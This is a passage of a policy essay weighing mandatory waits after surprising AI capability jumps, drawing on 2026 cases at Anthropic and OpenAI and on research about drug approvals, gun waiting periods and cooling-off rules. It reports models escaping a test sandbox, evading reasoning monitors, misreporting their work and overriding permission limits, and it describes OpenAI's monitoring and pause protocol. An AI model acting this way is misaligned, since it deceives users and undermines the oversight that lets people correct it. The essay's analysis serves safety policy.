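If the purpose of the wait is to give decision-makers time to think, it should start when they learn of the result. A 14-day wait that starts at the end of training leaves only one day for thought if the surprising score arrives on day 13. The wait can be short, probably days or a few weeks, and it should bar steps that are hard to reverse, such as releasing the model publicly or giving the whole company access to it. It should also end on a set date, because if it ended as soon as the leadership felt ready, the people in a hurry would decide how long it lasted.

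Testers have to use the model to gather evidence, so the rule has to permit the kinds of use that reveal problems. Wang's rule would bar ordinary internal use, so testers would have to imitate the kind of complex staff work that exposed the problems in early versions of Mythos Preview. The number of days is also a poor measure of how much evidence testers gather. If they need 30,000 realistic sessions, they need 60 days at 500 sessions a day but only 6 days at 5,000. Requiring a minimum amount of testing as well as a minimum number of days would better ensure that they gather enough evidence. Wang expects X, the required number of days, to rise partly because problems with long tasks, memory and large groups of cooperating models take longer to appear.

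Other people can prepare only if they know that something is coming, so a secret 90-day wait would not help defenders. For software flaws, the waiting period should start when the developer warns the software's maintainers, and its length should depend on how fast they can release a fix and how fast users install it. The rule should bar general release but allow defenders early access, much as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. There is less reason to bar internal use, provided the company can keep the model from being stolen or escaping its controls.

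Governments and the public may need access to the model during the wait in order to prepare. Patel wants it released then partly because he thinks wide use would make people aware of what AI can do. Releasing the model and withholding it are each reasonable for different dangers. Early public access helps a government understand a model's effect on jobs, but if the model is strong at hacking, early access also helps attackers before defenders have finished their repairs. A developer facing both problems might release the model with its hacking abilities restricted.

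Of the current proposals, Wang's is most clearly about evidence, since it starts with a minimum period of testing. Amodei's wait is mainly meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. Gould and Bostock quote his comparison with a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. On this view, the delay is useful even if nobody studies the new model while it lasts. It can still give safety researchers time to prepare before the next generation arrives. But it gives little help to someone who has to patch software against the current generation, since customers may already have the model.

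### Why none of these is a rule about surprise

Three of the waits (Amodei's, Anthropic's and Wang's) cover only some models, chosen by how much a model advances rather than by what its developer forecast. The other three cover all models. If Anthropic's 14-day commitment had existed earlier in 2026, it would have covered Claude Mythos 5, which set a record at the expected pace. It might not have covered Claude Opus 5, which rose above the trend for its line without clearly setting a record.

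OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies include provisions on unexpected capability gains, but these set no minimum delay. The AI Futures Project suggests in its discussion of safety cases that companies may need contingency plans in case a training run "ends up more capable than expected", but it does not propose a minimum wait as one of those plans.

One practical reason to prefer an advance over a surprise as the trigger is that an auditor can compare a new model with an old one without relying on a forecast that the developer may have made too high or too vague. A surprise can also start the wait too early. If a checkpoint beats its forecast on 1 February and starts a 14-day wait, but training continues until 1 March, the wait expires on 15 February, two weeks before there is a finished model to hold back. A surprise rule would need to restart the wait for the final model, or count from the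 surprising result or the end of training, whichever comes later.

A rule like Amodei's would already cover most surprising frontier models, at least for research use. A surprise trigger would therefore matter in two situations. It could cover a smaller model that does much better than forecast without setting a record, and it could extend the wait for a frontier model to uses the ordinary rule allows, including sale. The second seems more important for a jump in hacking ability, because much of the danger comes from outsiders using the model.

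## What developers did after unexpected results in 2026

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's sets a minimum wait after a surprising result, so in 2026 the two companies decided case by case what to hold back and for how long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra turned out to be unusually capable. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor. Anthropic later delayed a training run even though nothing had gone wrong.

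### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic could tell early in training that Mythos Preview would probably be very capable, and worried that the model might damage the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic delayed widespread internal use to run a 24-hour alignment review. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

Testing then revealed the leap in hacking ability. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, 42 days after internal use began, the company gave the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only. Other customers waited until June, when Anthropic released a version that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*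 called safer. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's product heads, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

Outsiders therefore waited between six weeks and more than three months, while staff waited one day. Yet the reckless behaviour that alarmed Anthropic occurred during internal use. The company was more cautious about misuse by outsiders, which it could foresee, than about a problem it discovered only by using the model.

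### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI was already slowing down when it got its surprising result. In July, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not one of them. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and decided workload by workload what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results) on its latest models intended for release.

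OpenAI's accounts of this two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra result as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the pause only to the incident. If the later account is right, the pause is evidence of how OpenAI responds to actual damage, not to a high score.

The score came in early August. After a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. Its policy requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so it paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. A White House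 official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI used some of the time to check the result. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In other assessments, it took over a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical.

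OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers following "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

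OpenAI had not published a planned release date, so the 27 days cannot be used to measure how long it delayed the release. It may have spent some of that time on ordinary preparation, and some of the delay came earlier. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by 刘 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says Sam Altman stated in August that the training pause would affect more distant releases and that a new model was still coming soon. But a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late, partly because everything had stopped after Hugging Face and partly because OpenAI then took extra time for safety.

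### What changed before Astra's release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several changes to internal work. The company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and isolated risky workloads more strictly. It also began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools. The change closest to a waiting period is that new Astra models now have to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available inside the company as coding agents.

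OpenAI also built a system to monitor customers' use, based on the internal one and on what it had learned from using Astra internally. It would have learned less if it had barred all internal use. The Hugging Face incident revealed that OpenAI's research environment was less protected than its public products. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the protections already on those products would have prevented the break-in.

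The model itself looked better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most measures:

- It refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.
- In a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

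However, OpenAI attributes the better alignment partly to changes in pretraining data and to other long-running work. Work done in the weeks after 7 August produced the encryption and much of the monitoring, but probably not most of the improvement in conduct.

A serious problem also remained after the delay. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

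### The 30-minute rule

On 18 August, OpenAI also described a rule for pausing individual activities. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to more sophisticated automated investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

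Suppose the monitors detect a suspicious action at 2:00 pm. If the alert goes out at 2:30 and OpenAI's staff take their full half-hour, the activity stops at 3:00. The staff can stop it sooner, but an AI agent can do a lot in an hour, so the rule limits damage more than it prevents it.

Under this rule, somebody has to show that an activity is harmless before it continues, so uncertainty leads to a pause. Ordinarily, the activity would continue until somebody showed that it was dangerous. A mandatory wait after a surprising jump would likewise make pausing the default for a whole model.

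But the 30-minute rule addresses an easier problem. Staff only need to determine whether a particular action crossed a particular boundary, and they can usually check the record of what the model did. After a surprising score, a developer faces the much vaguer question of what else it has misunderstood. The rule also sets no minimum length for the pause, so teams can restart the activity as soon as they are satisfied. OpenAI wrote only that teams are "expected to" pause, so they may have some discretion even about that.

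OpenAI requires this monitoring for all models at least as capable as Sol during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools. After 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, first reported the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but researchers testing it had raised concerns.

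Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence may well explain both the new ability and the new fault, since a model that does not give up when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks and also override more limits.

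Three days before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models within hours of the disclosure, its second such halt in three months. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Outsiders cannot tell how much these events affected the decision.

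OpenAI never released this model, although Beaumont described the decision as a delay. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) mentions existing prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model in the same family, so that one did come out. OpenAI released its next large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation.

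OpenAI seems to have fixed one fault better than the other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those that simulate work by agents. This suggests that OpenAI had largely reversed the decline in respecting limits. But the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers under "Blocker Deception". This resembles the dishonesty in GPT-6.1 Astra, but because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it is unclear how much of that dishonesty OpenAI removed. Evidently the company did not treat every decline in honesty as a reason to cancel a release.

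Mowshowitz is sceptical even of the similar scores, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. An equally good result from the newer model is therefore weaker evidence that it behaves well.

A rule about surprising capability jumps might not have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that the model was more capable than its predecessors, which is normal for a new model, but did not report that it had exceeded a forecast. The problem showed up in ordinary tests of conduct. A 60-day wait would have left OpenAI with the same faulty model, because the remedy was to build a different one.

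### Anthropic's delayed training run

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to allow time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei, the CEO, said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

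In August, after OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by November, Anthropic was delaying a model that did not exist yet, so no test result could have triggered the decision.

Anthropic knew without a surprising result that its security needed work before it trained a stronger model. Delaying training also avoids the problem OpenAI faced in the Astra case, when it had to secure a dangerous model while still developing it. But someone has to choose such a delay without a score to justify it, and a rule triggered by surprising results cannot require it.

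### How a fixed minimum would have applied

The companies held back very different things, but they always decided for themselves when to continue.

| Model | What the company held back | How long | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Widespread internal use | 24 hours | The model passed an alignment review |
| Mythos Preview | General release | Until June | Anthropic released a safer version |
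| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work below the new security standard | Varied by workload | The work met the standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place |
| GPT-6 Astra | Release | 27 days from the announcement | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Permanently | OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra instead |
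| Anthropic's next model | Pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic has to be satisfied with its progress |

A fixed minimum wait would have changed only some of these decisions. Suppose a law had barred external release for 60 days after a surprising result. If the 60 days had run from 7 August, GPT-6 Astra could not have come out until 6 October, 33 days later than it did. If they had run from the start of internal use, Mythos Preview could not have been released externally until 25 April. General customers would not have noticed, but the organisations that used it to repair their software would have received it 18 days later unless the law exempted them. A 14-day minimum would not have delayed either release, but if it had also covered internal use, Anthropic's staff would have started using Mythos Preview about two weeks later.

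Nobody knows whether the extra 33 days would have prevented any harm, or whether releasing Astra earlier would have caused any. The effect of surprise is also hard to separate from other factors, because OpenAI was responding to a break-in and a high score within weeks of each other while the whole industry was under pressure to slow down. Neither company published a forecast for its model in advance, so even Mythos Preview and Astra are surprising jumps only in a loose sense.

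Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. Online commenters quoted by 刘 asked how outsiders could verify that OpenAI had finished its security work, and suspected that a "safety pause" might become a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. Anthropic disclosed its delay in an essay promoting new legislation, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. These incentives are a reason for caution, but they do not fully explain the companies' behavior, since admitting that a new model misleads its users is poor advertising and OpenAI gave up a planned release.

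Selection bias is a bigger problem. Developers announce when they slow down, but a company that got a surprising score, considered it briefly and released the model on schedule would have had little reason to tell anyone.

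## Whether haste after a surprise leads to worse decisions

Premise 3 is that people decide worse when they hurry after a surprise. Testing it requires distinguishing haste from speed. OpenAI's 27 days before releasing GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's one-day review of Claude Mythos Preview do not by themselves show whether either company decided badly.

A fast decision is hasty only if it is made before using relevant evidence that was worth waiting for. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $100 million, and a test would catch the fault four times in five. If the developer can cheaply repair a fault it finds, the test is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 million = $8 million. If each day of delay costs $500,000, skipping the test is hasty if it would take five days ($2.5 million), but not if it would take 20 days ($10 million).

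By this standard, Anthropic's 24-hour review may not have been hasty. It missed reckless behaviour that appeared in long sessions of real work, and another week of the same tests would probably have missed it too. The Rennes drug trial of 2016 is a clearer case of haste, because staff gave the other volunteers another dose the morning after one volunteer had gone to hospital.

### Fast decisions in companies

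Studies of business strategy conflict on whether deciding fast helps or hurts, and Shepherd (2020), in the European Management Review, noted that there are few of them. The best-known study favourable to speed is Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of eight microcomputer firms. Executives who decided fast used more information and developed more alternatives than slow ones. They also consulted widely but relied mainly on a few experienced advisers. Their firms performed better.

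Judge and Miller refined this result in 1991. In every setting they studied, fast decision-makers considered many alternatives at once. But speed was associated with better performance only in "high-velocity" environments, where conditions change quickly, as they surely do in the AI industry.

On the other side, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed decision making at an Internet start-up for 19 months. They described a trap in which fast decisions create pressure for even faster ones, and Shepherd cites the study as evidence that speed can lead to bankruptcy. An AI developer could fall into the same trap. If it releases a surprising model early, its rivals bring their own releases forward, customers expect the next model sooner, and the next surprising result gets even less attention.

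None of this settles much about whether deciding fast causes better performance. Good management may lead a firm both to decide fast and to perform well, and many Internet start-ups of that period failed whether they decided quickly or slowly. These studies also measured success for the company, and releasing a model that is very good at hacking could be a good decision for its developer but a bad one for everyone who runs old software.

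Still, Eisenhardt's study is evidence against equating quick decisions with careless ones. The fast executives she studied were not hasty in the sense above, since they used more of the available evidence. If AI developers work the same way, a fixed minimum waiting period would slow them down without improving their decisions.

### Overload and unheeded warnings

A surprising score usually arrives when staff are already busy preparing a launch. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of how ordinary interruptions can pile up until an organisation stops coping. In the model, a moderate backlog makes people work harder, which reduces it. Beyond some point, stress makes them less effective, so the backlog grows and the stress gets worse.

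A simple version with invented numbers shows the tipping point. Suppose a team with B unresolved problems clears B × (20 − B) / 10 of them a day, and 7.5 new ones arrive each day. At a backlog of 5, the team clears exactly 7.5 a day, so the backlog stays constant. If 8 extra problems arrive at once, the backlog rises to 13, the team clears 9.1 a day, and it recovers. If 12 extra problems arrive instead, the backlog rises to 17, which is past the tipping point of 15. The team then clears only 5.1 a day and never catches up.

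Halting new work can help the team recover. If arrivals fall to 2 a day, the team can reduce even a backlog of 17, getting it below 15 within a day. But a waiting period that bars one use of a model may not reduce arrivals, because the same people could spend the wait preparing the launch and training the next model. OpenAI's decision in the summer to stop risky workloads after the Hugging Face break-in was closer to what the team in this example needs. The theory also concerns the number of routine problems, so it supports relief for overloaded staff whether or not any score has surprised them.

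People also need more than time to notice a warning. Marcus and Nichols, in *On the Edge*, followed two nuclear power facilities over several years and found that how attention, knowledge and resources were spread through the organisation influenced whether people recognised potential problems and how they interpreted them. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, lists three ways organisations fail to handle warnings: blind spots in what they know, denial of the risk, and structures that keep information from the right people. A waiting period would help with some blind spots but less with denial, since a manager who dismisses a risk can easily dismiss it again two months later.

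One of Choo's cases is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing during launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers who had seen the strike on film wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them. Columbia broke apart on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described strong schedule pressure at NASA, which was trying to launch a section of the space station by 19 February 2004. However, 16 days passed between the strike and the re-entry, longer than Anthropic's 14-day wait, so the managers had time to look for evidence but did not use it.

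Foam had also come loose on earlier flights without causing a disaster, which made the strike seem routine. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this kind of reasoning in experiments in 2008. Participants rated the manager of a space mission about as highly after a near miss, where only luck had prevented failure, as after an ordinary success. Knowing about near misses also made people more willing to take a risk.

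Anthropic could have taken the few dozen incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview as a sign that the model was safe, since none ended in catastrophe, but it treated them as a warning. A waiting period could encourage the mistake Anthropic avoided, because sixty days without an incident may feel like evidence of safety even if nobody ran a test that could have shown otherwise.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

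The most direct evidence on hurried decisions comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees and, in return, set review deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for 90% of drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

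These deadlines created a natural experiment, because some approvals came just before the deadline, when the pressure to finish was greatest, and others came earlier or later. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely than the others to turn out to have safety problems.

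The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the FDA approves the "vast majority" of new drugs on or shortly before the deadline. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published a correction, but maintained that the FDA's records also contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

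In the corrected figures, which Fierce Healthcare summarised, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. Only 28% of the drugs count as near-deadline here, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides must have used different dates or counted differently.

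That dispute matters because so few drugs had problems. The percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 at other times. If four of the 13 had the wrong dates and belonged in the other group, the rates would be 9 in 84 and 15 in 230, or about 11% and 7%, and more than half of the effect would disappear.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* with a larger dataset of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first checked that the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Among priority drugs with a six-month deadline, those still under review were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, that likelihood had fallen nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such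 peak.

The researchers then compared the later records of 337 drugs. A drug approved in the deadline month or the month before had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. These estimates are very imprecise, as the standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

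The FDA might approve easy drugs early and reach the deadline only with the hard ones, which would have caused more problems even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the 1992 law, and the pattern held. If difficulty alone were responsible, the older drugs should have shown the same problem.

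They also suggested how rushing could do harm. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained about hurrying to finish drug labels at the end of a review and having too little time to consult outside advisers. After the deadlines took effect, advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs before approval. The committees also seemed to review near-deadline drugs less often than others, though this difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If this account is right, it closely fits the definition of haste, because the agency made decisions without using expertise that was available.

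FDA officials continued to disagree. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 paper had omitted obvious confounding variables and that its data contained clear errors. After they cleaned the data and added those variables, the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

 

Some of the same critics published a broader analysis, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They looked for anything in the FDA's reviews that could have predicted later safety problems. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that they examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received new warnings. Knowing how close to its deadline the FDA had approved a drug did not help predict either outcome.

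This result is weaker than it sounds because 11 withdrawals are too few to reliably detect even a doubling of risk. If 28% of the drugs were near-deadline and the deadline had no effect, about 3 of the 11 withdrawals should fall in that group. If being near the deadline doubled the risk, about 5 should.

The 2017 paper also concludes that reviewers apparently could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, extra weeks with the same data would not have helped. The same may be true of faults in an AI model that appear only after long or widespread use.

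### The December rush

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoids the dispute over review deadlines by looking at dates with no official importance for drug regulators, such as the end of the year. December had 15% of the year's approvals in the United States and 21% in a group of other countries and the European Union, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither place had a rise before the other's holiday. The researchers think regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

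Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. They were no more novel than other drugs, and the researchers found no sign that regulators had saved difficult cases for the end of the year. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications either, because drugs whose application dates implied a December decision were no worse than others. In the United States, when December's share of a year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reported adverse effects, which fits the idea that overload makes decisions worse.

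I find this more convincing than the deadline studies because the calendar has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. But with the fullest controls, the American December result was significant only at the 10% level, though the European one was stronger. A popular drug also collects more reports because more people take it. Controlling for market size in the United States did not change the findings, but such controls are never perfect.

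Cohen and colleagues estimated that rushed drug reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year. They multiplied 77 drugs approved in December by 1,200 adverse-event reports each and by 20% to get about 18,500 extra reports, then took the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused every reported death, but a report records only a suspicion that it did. They also could not measure how many patients the drugs helped, and they acknowledged that faster approval might do more good than harm if regulators are usually too cautious.

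Cohen and colleagues suggest that the rush produced approvals rather than rejections because people judge regulators by how many drugs they approve, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. AI developers face a similar imbalance, because customers and investors see a release immediately but nobody can point to the incident that a delay prevented.

One of their remedies resembles a waiting period. Drugs approved during a rush would go into a "holding tank" for one more evaluation, for example in early January, before companies could sell them. The conditions under which the regulator decided would trigger this evaluation, regardless of the drug's test results. An AI version might require a second review whenever a developer approves a release within days of a surprising result or in the same week as a rival's launch.

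### More time, or better use of it?

I think the drug studies make it more likely than not that deadline pressure worsens some decisions, but I would not put a number on the effect. Even the corrected 2008 figures, taken at face value, imply about one extra safety problem for every ten drugs approved near a deadline, so regulators would have had to slow about ten reviews to prevent one problem.

The company studies and Columbia suggest that using the available time well matters more than having a lot of it. These findings are compatible, because people need time to use information. In one laboratory experiment, more information improved decisions when people were not under time pressure. When they were, more information helped at first and then made decisions worse. If a developer responds to a surprising score by ordering ten more evaluations without moving the launch date, the extra reports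 could therefore reduce its understanding.

This supports a limited version of premise 3. A wait should help when staff are under pressure to finish, relevant evidence is within reach, and somebody has the time and authority to act on it. It would do little for a team like Eisenhardt's fast executives, or for managers like those at NASA who did not pursue available evidence.

These studies also differ from the situation in premise 3, because FDA reviewers were usually not dealing with a surprise. The studies therefore don't show whether surprise itself makes people hurry. Surprise may instead slow them down, as it seems to have done at OpenAI after the Astra result.

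A review deadline limits how long a review can take, while a waiting period sets the minimum time before release. Removing a deadline could therefore reduce pressure without adding a waiting period. A waiting period can also create a new deadline. If a law bars release for 60 days, the sales team will probably plan the launch for day 61, and a tester who finds something worrying on day 58 will face the same pressure as an FDA reviewer in the last week before a six-month deadline. A developer could reduce this risk by setting a launch date only after the testers have reported.

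## Whether delay alone changes decisions

Removing a deadline gives people time to use evidence. A compulsory wait might also change a decision even if nobody learns anything new, because a choice that seems right on Monday can seem foolish by Friday. A cooling-off period relies on this effect alone, whereas during a review period somebody examines the thing in question. Lawmakers have imposed both kinds of wait outside AI, with different results.

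### Waiting for a gun

Some American states make handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive the gun after buying it. If the wish to harm somebody passes quickly, the delay should prevent some deaths. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examined every change in these laws between 1970 and 2014. It compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states, adjusting for factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides (95% interval roughly 5% to 28%). Killings by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch weapons.

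The study also helps to separate the effect of delay from that of inspection. In 1994 a federal law, the Brady Act, required background checks on handgun buyers and a five-day wait so that local police could carry them out. The wait was new in 19 states. Other states already had a wait or could check buyers almost instantly. Because some states had checks without a wait, Luca and colleagues could estimate the two effects separately. The wait again reduced gun homicides by 17%, while the checks had no clear effect. If this is right, the wait helped by giving buyers time to cool off, although Congress intended it to give police time for checks. However, without adjustments for background checks and other factors, the reduction in the Brady period was only about 10% and not statistically significant.

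A later study is less encouraging. Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, estimated the effects of ten gun policies together, using data from 1979 to 2019. For waiting periods, their central estimate was 1% fewer gun homicides after five years, with a 95% interval from 13% fewer to 14% more. They assumed in advance that a single law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls estimates towards zero. But this assumption would shrink an estimate as precise as Luca's only from 17% to about 12%, so it cannot explain most of the gap. The methods also differed. Luca and colleagues compared average death rates with and without a wait, whereas Schell and colleagues relied on year-to-year changes soon after a law took effect. A true reduction of 5% to 13% would fit both intervals.

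The evidence on suicide is also mixed. Luca and colleagues found 7% fewer gun suicides with their full set of adjustments, but the effect nearly vanished once they allowed each state its own long-term trend. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, found a 12% reduction, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, using county records from 1959 to 2019. Each extra day of waiting was associated with a further reduction, as we would expect if delay itself mattered.

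Some of their other results are hard to believe. They report 14.4 fewer deaths per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population. That should have reduced the overall rate by far more than 0.92. When states repealed their waiting periods, suicides without guns rose by 12.6% and gun suicides by 4.5%. Repealing a gun law should not affect suicides without guns more than gun suicides, so something else was probably changing in those states.

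Reviews of the research have not settled the question. A 2005 review of seven studies could not determine whether waiting periods worked, according to Public Health Law Research. In RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), project leader Andrew Morral still called the rigorous evidence on many gun policies "surprisingly limited". When RAND (2026) announced the last planned edition of its review, covering 207 studies, it highlighted increased confidence in a different policy, laws that require a permit before purchase and usually involve vetting the buyer.

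I think short waits to buy a gun probably prevent some gun deaths, but the size of the effect is very uncertain and depends on whether people can avoid the wait. Arnold and Priestley estimated in 2025 that waits reduce gun suicides by about 5%, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period (summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*).

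### Cancelling a purchase

American consumers have three days to cancel certain contracts, including most door-to-door sales and many home improvements. Lawmakers hoped that buyers would recover from a hard sell once the salesperson had left. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, asked businesses how often buyers cancel. His assistants called 1,875 businesses, and 200 agreed to answer. Of those, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among these 155, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did.

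Nearly nine in ten businesses declined to take part, and the survey included no businesses that sold only door to door, the original target of the rules. But older evidence points the same way. A 1981 survey sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, covered more than 1,400 consumers. Many had bought something from a door-to-door seller or in a similar setting, and none had used the right to cancel.

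Few buyers cancelled, partly because most were satisfied. Also, about 82% said the item they had ordered did not arrive until the three days were over, so they could not inspect it while they could still cancel. The right to cancel could still discourage high-pressure selling, though Sovern thought cancellations were probably too rare for that. He told Marketplace (2024) that these rights may do little good but also cost little.

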